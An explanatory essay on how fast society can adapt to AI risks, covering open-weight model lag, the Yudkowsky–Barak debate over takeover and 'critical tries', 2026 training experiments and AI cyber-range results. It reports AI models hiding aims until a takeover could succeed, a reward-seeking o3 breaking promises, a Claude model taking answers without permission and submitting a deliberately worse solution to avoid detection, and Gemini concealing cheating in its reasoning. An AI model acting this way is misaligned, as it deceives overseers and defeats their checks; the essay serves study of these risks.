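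Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle. People assess the risks, compare possible responses, put the best ones in place, measure the results, and then start again. The adaptation lag is the time one round takes, and a round can stall at any step. The response to leaded petrol stalled at assessing the risk, and the response to steamboat boiler explosions stalled at acting on published findings. Most measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. AI's risks may be especially hard to assess because its part in a harm is often indirect. For example, it is harder to count the votes that a faked recording changed than to count cases of lung cancer.

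### How long the buffer lasts

Society has to adapt to deliberate misuse before the adaptation buffer ends, which is when dangerous people can get the capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for making the most of the buffer. She was responding to a 2025 proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding models against theft and building in safeguards.

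She thinks this would fail because any particular ability quickly gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it. Governments can keep track of the few companies able to train the best model, because that gets more expensive each year. But to stop novices from getting help to engineer smallpox, a government would have to watch more people every year. Nuclear controls would have the same problem if building a bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

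Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's supervision, so the buffer is roughly as long as the time these models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and the studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimate this lag as the time since a closed model first matched today's best open one.

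| Ability | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| General capability, on a home computer's graphics chip | Up to a year | Epoch AI, August 2025 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so that buffer may be shrinking. However, some of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

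Open-weight models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag between them is short. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps that April, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't show when open models will match them.

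The lag starts when a closed model is released, though its developer will have known for some time what it can do. That extra time helps society only if the developer warns the people who would have to build defences.

Price also limits how many people can use a capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. Someone with $1,000 to spend could afford it in about 11 months.

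The price falls fastest at the beginning, by 75-fold a year when a score is newly reached and by 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that this is because companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily between those two rates, the $10,000 task would cost about $270 after the first year. Defenders would then have the least time just after learning that the danger exists.

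*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall. After adjusting for quality, prices for AI services roughly halved each year, which would bring the same task down to about $4,800 and then $2,300 a year later. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce much more text while reasoning. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more widely, from about a threefold to a thousandfold fall per year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

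Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas an attacker would look for the cheapest model that works, as Roodman and Bye did. But a real attack takes many steps, and a model that answers exam questions cheaply may fail at a long job. The 13-fold rate is probably a fair guide for short, well-defined tasks and too high for long ones. By these estimates, defenders have roughly six months before a competent group can run a new capability without supervision, and perhaps one or two years before almost anyone can.

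To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers hold back open versions for a while and that researchers forecast capabilities before they exist, so that preparation starts sooner. Forecasting could add more time. If the buffer is six months, a warning a year before release triples the time available.

In early 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as the moment to start preparing. Her suggestions, which she offers as a non-expert's sketch, include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Most of these would also help in a natural epidemic, so the money would not be wasted if the forecast was wrong.

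She does not expect buffers to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals getting better tools but no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Why institutions might have decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates invention, application and diffusion. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies apply them in products. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work, and laboratory breakthroughs do little to speed it up.

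Electricity is their main historical example. Its benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Owners had to work out these changes by trial and error.

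Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly predicted what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to learn faster.

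Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. The survey is old by AI standards, and a low share can grow quickly. A share of 2% that doubled every year would pass 60% within five years.

Evidence from 2026 on how much time society has is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that the computers now being built could support more agents than the United States has workers. But companies may build capacity long before customers find a use for it. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that test scores exaggerate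 how useful a model is at work. It doesn't show that the gap will last for decades, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now take months to master tests that were meant to challenge them for years.

The bigger problem is that slow diffusion only protects people from harms that come with ordinary use. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, while a criminal can skip these steps. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of the open release of dangerous models points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If attackers take up AI in weeks and defenders take decades, slow diffusion makes society less safe.

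Narayanan and Kapoor want society to prepare for misuse, and resilience is their main answer to catastrophic risks. A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner reaches much the same conclusion for similar reasons. The practical difference is urgency, since someone who expects a transition lasting decades has less reason to rush to build defences than someone who expects a buffer of six months.

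### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect society to have far less time. They argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress could take ten years or less. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, estimates that the intellectual work AI models can do grows more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, AI systems that did as much research as all the world's scientists would do more than twenty times as much a year later, while the number of human scientists would hardly change. The paper's forecast does not depend on AI improving its own software in a loop, or on developers continuing to add computing power.

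If technological change sped up, parliaments, courts and voters would not speed up to match. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. If everything had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American discussions, later said that with only a day to decide, the participants would probably have chosen a much more aggressive response.

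This comparison is slightly misleading, because faster technology would mainly bring crises closer together, not necessarily make each one shorter. If a century normally produces five dangerous technologies, they arrive about 20 years apart, but in a compressed century they would arrive two years apart. If society took seven years to deal with the first, as it did with emergency reactor cooling, three more would appear in the meantime.

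Research labour alone may not produce progress this fast, because drugs also need trials and machines need factories. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organisations, which society won't and shouldn't allow AI developers to speed up without limit. But both forecasts could be partly right, since laboratories might produce a century's worth of inventions in ten years while schools and hospitals take decades to use them.

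The danger would then come from inventions that a small group can use without waiting for everyone else. An army, for example, can use a new weapon before the rest of the economy reorganises. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes new weapons of mass destruction and AI that helps autocrats take or keep power. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

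### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans applied from February 2025, almost four years after the proposal. ChatGPT came out midway through this process, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law designed around particular uses. If open models lag the frontier by six months, they could catch up seven times in the period between a law like this being proposed and first taking effect.

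Governments can act much faster when an agency already has the power to do so. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. Automated trading probably played a part. About five weeks later, regulators approved new circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. They already had authority over the stock exchanges, so they did not have to ask Congress for it.

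Quick measures can leave important gaps. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models covers the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it did not cover open ones. Reviewing a closed model can warn defenders about the abilities they will face, but it can't stop an open model with the same abilities from appearing a few months later.

Many defences don't need a new law, so comparing a buffer of months with a law that takes years is too pessimistic in one respect. A hospital can replace its old software and a health ministry can buy masks under the powers they already have. Legislators can also give an agency emergency powers before a danger appears. This makes the speed of legislation less important, but somebody still has to pay for the masks and install the software.

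### Whether AI can speed up adaptation

If AI can do a century of research in ten years, it might also help people adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could greatly improve coordination and government. Bernardi and colleagues recommend using the most capable systems for defence before attackers get anything as good. Defending software is the most favourable case, because a program can both find a flaw and write the fix.

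How much time this saves depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose adaptation normally takes 36 months and AI makes part of the work ten times faster. If AI speeds up half the work, adaptation still takes about 20 months. It has to speed up nine-tenths of the work to cut that to about seven months, which is roughly the lag of open-weight models.

AI could probably do much of the assessment, such as reading incident reports, testing models and comparing possible rules. It can't do much to shorten a clinical trial that follows patients for a year, or make rival parties agree. Toner thinks it's only partly true that a better model can defend against a weaker one, because people still have to build the better model into products and get organisations to use them. For example, an electricity company with 20-year-old control systems won't become safer as soon as a better model comes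 out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against leaving every problem to future AI. Some challenges may arrive before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities may close early. A treaty on a new weapon, for instance, is probably easier to negotiate before any country has built it.

People could save more time by removing the slow human steps, but this is also dangerous. In another of Bernardi and colleagues' examples, organisations hand over more and more decisions because AI seems to make them more efficiently. The decisions and the records behind them become too complicated for people to check, so the organisations use other AI systems to audit them. Nobody intends any harm, but people gradually lose the ability to oversee what happens. The suggested remedy is for government agencies to remove a harmful AI system from its position, much as they break up a monopoly. This works only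 if the agencies still make their own decisions and have staff who can recognise a mistake without asking an AI.

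## The objection that the largest failure cannot be learned from, 2022 to 2026

A government can remove a harmful AI system only while it is still in charge. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been warning about AI for about two decades, argued that a single failure could end that control. He said developers would sooner or later run an AI able to kill everyone, and that it would do so if its goals were wrong. He called this the "first critical try". Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but on his account, if this try failed, nobody would survive to learn from it.

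The dispute is about alignment, making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky thought people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they have solved other hard engineering problems. He expected them to have neither. He guessed that about two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too, so a careful developer in the lead could not wait long.

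He also doubted that weak systems would reveal the problems of strong ones. An AI that behaves well only to deceive its developers, for example, has to be clever enough to know they are watching. If about half of all alignment problems first appear after this one, they will appear in systems that may already be hiding things. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what the problems were.

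Paul Christiano, who had proposed the definition of slow takeoff given earlier, replied that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims. Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expected ordinary research to give a lot of feedback about what works. Another researcher, Sam Marks, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it.

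Yudkowsky's defenders say he never held the second claim, and it would be an odd thing to believe. The remaining disagreement is about how many of a dangerous AI's faults developers can find and fix in weaker systems. Suppose the AI would have 20 faults, each with an independent 50% chance of causing disaster. If developers fix 15 of them, they have learned a great deal, but their chance of avoiding disaster is still only about 3% (0.5^5). Fixing 19 would raise that chance to 50%.

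### When a critical try exists

In one sense, critical tries are everywhere, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water is betting that it isn't poisoned, and couldn't learn from being wrong. People don't worry because poison is so unlikely. They also get some very hard things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising on similar tasks where mistakes do less harm. A critical try is frightening only when failure is fairly likely and there is no similar enough task to practise on safely.

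For AI, Carlsmith ties the idea to the moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four versions of this moment:

| What could disempower humanity | What has to go wrong | How hard it is to keep AI from getting this power |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | That AI tries | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI |
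| Several AIs acting together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain the others |
| Many AIs seeking power separately within a short time | They make similar choices at about the same time | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating doesn't help |
| Many AIs seeking power separately over a long time | People fail to correct one case before the next | Easier than over a short time, because people have longer to react |

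The last row is close to the ordinary problem of adaptation. If one AI escapes human control and another escapes in a different country six months later, governments have six months to deal with the first. They would not have that time if a war gave many AI systems the chance to escape in the same week.

In Carlsmith's analysis, whether there is a critical try depends partly on human choices. Governments and companies can try to prevent any single AI from becoming strong enough to win alone. But they would most likely do this by having other powerful AIs watch it, and people would then depend on those AIs not joining it.

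### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the central difficulty of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) the gap "between before and after". Developers have to do all their testing before the point at which an AI that tried to take over would succeed, and rely on the results after it.

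Space probes have the same problem. Engineers can test a probe on Earth for years, but after launch they can't reach it to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI to nuclear reactors, and the earlier account of Chicago Pile-1 comes from their book's online supplement. Fermi knew roughly how far he could safely go, but AI developers don't. The book also likens AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung is the top.

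*What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page in the same supplement, argues that slower progress would not remove the gap. It does not forecast how AI will develop, and allows that the dangerous point could be six months or more than a decade away. In either case, it argues, AI keeps improving and gaining power, while humans can't improve themselves at the same rate. In its account, the point of no return comes when any group of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself.

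Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher whose exchange with Yudkowsky opened this dispute, objected that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. He is right that a few famous accidents are weak evidence of how often such projects fail. The world's commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have been severely damaged.

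The history of those accidents partly supports each side. Smaller failures gave warning of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, much as Barak expects them to do with AI. But each time, the people who needed the warning didn't receive it, didn't understand it or didn't act on it. People had another chance after each accident because even a severe reactor accident leaves plenty of people alive to run other reactors.

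### Many models and growing failures

In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak mainly objects that the book describes only two kinds of AI, today's harmless models and superintelligence. He expects a long series of models in between, with different skills passing the human level at different times, so there will be no single moment when AI becomes superhuman. In hacking, for example, AI might first match a top expert, then a top team, and only later a leading state. Each step leaves time to study the last one, and people will have AI's help in defending themselves.

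Companies will also trust AI with more as it improves. Barak imagines AIs that begin with short coding tasks, then do the work of an intern, a junior employee and a manager of other AIs. Later ones might run a town, and then a province. For the book's scenario to happen, each of these AIs would have to hide its real aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak considers this possible but highly unlikely. If alignment is failing, he expects people to see failures grow from a leak of private data to much worse, well before one could kill everybody.

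He accepts that people might explain the failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". He also agrees that AI will eventually be so deeply built into the economy that if all the systems turned malicious at once, they could cause human extinction. He thinks it would be risky for a company without competitors to use its AI only internally, since the public would then see none of the steps. But he rejects the book's remedy, an almost total ban on developing AI, because he thinks continuous progress calls for very different policies.

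Suppose Barak is right, and the worst failure of each generation of models kills ten times as many people as the worst failure of the one before. Starting from a single death, it would take ten generations to reach the whole human population. After a failure that killed 1,000 people, about seven generations would remain. If a new generation arrived every six months, governments would have about three and a half years. The EU took slightly longer than that between proposing its AI Act and applying the first bans. Growing failures would be much better than no warning, but governments would have to respond to an early failure.

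### Whether misbehaviour shows before it can succeed

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can learn from the failure that kills them, which turned the discussion to whether an AI with bad goals would reveal those goals before it could defeat humanity.

In one commenter's example, an AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when that chance reaches 23%. The developers see nothing wrong for 22 days. On day 23 the AI makes an all-out attempt, so the danger arrives all at once even though AI capability has grown smoothly.

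The developers might be able to trick the AI into overestimating its chance of success by five percentage points. It would then try on day 18, when its real chance was 18%, and they would probably catch it. But if the AI waited until it thought its chance was 99%, the same trick would make it act when its real chance was 94%. The commenter added that nobody knows how an AI would make this decision or what threshold it would use, and that it may be impossible to measure how likely the AI thinks it is to succeed.

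Barak replied that this treats the AI as a single being that cares only about taking over. Many companies would be running many copies, and some would slip up. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of getting caught, the chance of catching at least one would be 88%. But copies of the same model may reason the same way and make the same choice, in which case 20 copies may provide little more warning than one.

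Another commenter described how the warnings could stop too early. AI systems might learn to hide their aims reliably at a much lower level of ability than they would need to take over. Researchers could then catch and study only the weaker systems, which would be a poor guide to the ones that escaped notice. Several generations of models could fall between those two levels and all seem well behaved.

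A commenter agreed with Barak that progress would be continuous but expected it to be very fast. He said he would be reassured by several cases of AI systems scheming against their developers, taking over a data centre and then getting caught, because people would have real opportunities to learn how to control AI of that strength. He did not expect this to happen before the first successful attempt, which is a useful prediction because events could prove it wrong.

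Another argument is that current safety methods make failures rarer without making the worst ones smaller. Nuclear accidents followed this pattern after Chernobyl. If AI follows it too, the size of past failures will be a poor guide to the size of the next one.

Someone also asked Barak to name the least worrying event he would expect to lead to a pause. It is a good question to settle beforehand, because a company that waits until after a failure to decide whether it is serious can always find a reason to think it isn't.

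### Problems that nobody can go back and fix

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026 and suggested calling the difficulty "irretrievability", because people kept taking "one try" to mean that nothing could be learned beforehand. He accepted that people can learn useful lessons from earlier systems, but gave three historical cases where such lessons had not been enough.

In 1982 NASA sent new software to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to make better use of its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. Its designers had made the software updatable from Earth so that engineers could fix mistakes, but this mistake removed that ability. An AI that interfered with its own off switch or monitoring would similarly damage people's ability to correct it.

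NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars in 1993. Fuel and oxidiser had most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. Engineers could test the parts in a vacuum on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months without gravity.

The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. They would have worked well in the First World War. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, which the French had expected to delay an army long enough for them to respond. France fell before it could apply the lesson.

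These cases show that careful people with relevant experience can still miss the fault that matters. They don't show how often this happens, since Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it failed. Readers pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and it won. Having only one try makes a mistake permanent, but it doesn't show how likely the mistake is.

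Yudkowsky has a separate reason for expecting failure. NASA's engineers knew the physics of their probes almost exactly, whereas AI developers understand far less well how their models think. He compares the developers to alchemists, who had many working recipes but could not predict what a new one would do. This argument is stronger than the historical cases, and it implies that understanding models better would reduce the danger even if developers still had only one try.

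### What training experiments found in 2026

Two findings from 2026 bear on whether developers would notice a model going wrong. Both involve reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that only seeks a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task in which they could keep a promise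 to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

The team did this with an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

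The late version was honest when it thought honesty would score well and dishonest when it thought the opposite. The model's beliefs about its grader affected its behavior more as training went on. Across 14 coding tests, the same tendency rose on average, though much more in some than in others. This doesn't mean training made the model break more promises overall. The early version also broke them often before it read any of the documents, and both sets of documents made it more honest, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

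If a model behaves well because it expects a test to reward good behaviour, passing an ordinary test is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading. Further training may not help, because the model might only learn more about what graders want. Some models recognised simpler versions of the experiment. When the researchers stated the grader's wishes openly, one later OpenAI model treated the statement as a test and sided with the users.

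But the experiment also supports Barak. The researchers detected a hidden tendency, measured its growth and published a method that other developers can use, with a model far too weak to take over anything. They studied versions without safety training, so their numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. Højmark and colleagues also recount a case from Anthropic, another AI company. Its Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then tried to hide this by submitting a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anthropic found out, partly because the model had written down its reasons.

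Google's result shows how developers can lose that kind of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the best ways to catch them cheating. In a small training run that was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts also changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

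Suppose the model cheated 100 times in a batch of tasks at the start, and that cheating itself rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of cheating | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was cheating more, and it cheated without saying so in its reasoning about four times as often. Somebody who read only the reasoning would have counted 10% fewer cases and concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly level. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

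Barak expects people to see failures grow before the worst one happens. Google's training run shows that visible failures can shrink while real ones grow, without the model planning it, because training rewarded the model for staying silent about them. Google noticed because it could check the solutions as well as the reasoning. Developers will find this harder on tasks where they can't easily tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

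### Whether preventing small failures makes the last one worse

If a great failure is coming anyway, it might be better for it to happen early, while AI is still fairly weak. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* to argue that making AI safer could be dangerous. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A friend should refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall and will let her climb higher before it happens.

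Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain. They suggest counting any event that is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

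It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is implausible, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

They consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others would limit the damage when a failure comes. A third group considers more than the first failure itself, such as what people would learn from it or the benefits of AI in the meantime.

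Cappelen and colleagues see the same three obstacles to each reply. First, every safeguard depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, which limits how reliable it can be. Second, achieving near-perfect safety is much harder than doing harm, as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. Third, even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse at the wrong moment could still cause a catastrophe.

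However, the optimists' case does not require perfection, because the economic models showed that a civilisation can last indefinitely if its yearly risk of ruin falls fast enough. If human error held the risk at 0.1% a year, ruin would eventually be certain, but the chance of surviving a century would still be about 90%.

The argument can also hold when the larger failure is not certain. Suppose that without safety measures, a failure is sure to kill 10,000 people, after which the danger ends. With them, there is a 90% chance of no failure and a 10% chance of one that kills a million. Expected deaths are then 100,000, ten times as many. The safety measures reduce expected deaths only if they cut the chance of the larger failure below 1%. Even a small remaining chance of a very large failure therefore matters a great deal, though different numbers could easily favour the safety measures.

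They argue that measures that limit damage can also make matters worse by making the date of a failure more variable. If the damage equals the square of the year in which the failure comes, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year one or year nine, the average date is the same but the average damage is 41. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the measures don't achieve their purpose, which is to reduce the damage a failure does in any given year.

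Their answer to people who expect to learn from failure is weaker still. They say that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb, which assumes the climber learns nothing between climbs. Steamboat inspectors, for example, cut the number of explosions without making each explosion deadlier. Preventing harm need not prevent learning. Airlines learn from dozens of accidents a year in which nobody dies, and AI developers can learn from near misses if they record and share them.

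The third premise fails for measures that keep AI from becoming more powerful. A reader in the online discussion *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objected that the paper overlooks pausing development, which is what people like Yudkowsky mainly want. A pause is like asking the climber to come down. The argument works best against measures that make AI just reliable enough to sell. Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI that seems safe will attract more money, which will bring dangerous systems sooner.

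They leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear power. It partly does, because containment buildings let American companies put larger reactors closer to cities than the old rule on distance would have allowed, which raised the possible harm from an accident. But in the accident at Three Mile Island, the containment building held back nearly all of the radioactivity.

### Levees

Levees are a well-known example of protection that makes failure more damaging. A levee, a bank built to keep a river or the sea off low land, stops frequent small floods. People then feel safe enough to build homes and factories behind it, so a flood that gets through destroys much more. The American geographer Gilbert White warned about this in the 1940s, and researchers now call it the levee effect. In New Orleans, many people lived on drained land that only levees and pumps kept habitable. When the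 defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, water covered about 80% of the city.

Whether a levee is worth building depends on how much people build behind it. Suppose a village floods every ten years and loses $1 million each time, an average of $100,000 a year. The village then builds a levee that stops all but one flood per century.

| Growth in property behind the levee | Loss per flood | Average loss per year |
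|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Tenfold | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Twentyfold | $20 million | $200,000 |

In the middle case, the next flood will be ten times as bad, but the average yearly loss is the same as before, and the villagers have gained the benefits of living and working on the land. The Armageddon argument depends only on the size of the next failure, so it implies that they shouldn't build the levee. That would often be bad advice for floods, but it is better advice when society might not recover from the next failure, because there would be no later years over which to average the loss.

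The levee effect also weakens when governments plan for it. In 1953 the North Sea broke through Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The Netherlands then built much stronger defences, and today its law requires greater protection where a flood would do more harm. The government can raise the standard for a dike as more people move in behind it. The country has not had a comparable sea flood since, although millions of its people live below sea level.

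Optimists about AI hope that safety will improve faster than the stakes grow. The Dutch had two advantages in pursuing the same goal: long records of storms and tides, which helped engineers estimate how high the sea might rise, and a disaster that persuaded the country to act but that it could survive.

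## Cyber capability in 2026: a test of giving defenders a head start

AI developers have nothing like the long records that Dutch engineers could use, but people in computer security have begun keeping records. Government testers publish the date when a model first breaks into a particular simulated network, and programmers log their repairs. In April 2026 Anthropic also ran something close to an experiment when it gave selected defenders access, before the public, to a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws.

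### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

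By mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower includes industrial control equipment, where a break-in could do physical damage.

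AISI then used a much harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It imitates a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts in November. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median solution cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

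The model succeeded 12 times out of 12, which shows with 95% confidence only that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker who fails can pay another $168 and try again.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI also called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models' abilities probably go further than one test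 can show.

So AI models went from occasional success against a weak network to reliable success against a hardened one in seven months. AISI can't say exactly how much harder the second network was. AISI had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to 4.7, and according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved on earlier models by more than even the shorter estimate predicted.

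OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with tighter safeguards, and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, a comparable model that people can run without any safeguards could arrive between March and June 2027.

### Who got the head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to companies whose software much of the world depends on. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first members. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Starting with big software makers was sensible, because one patch from Microsoft protects every customer who installs it.

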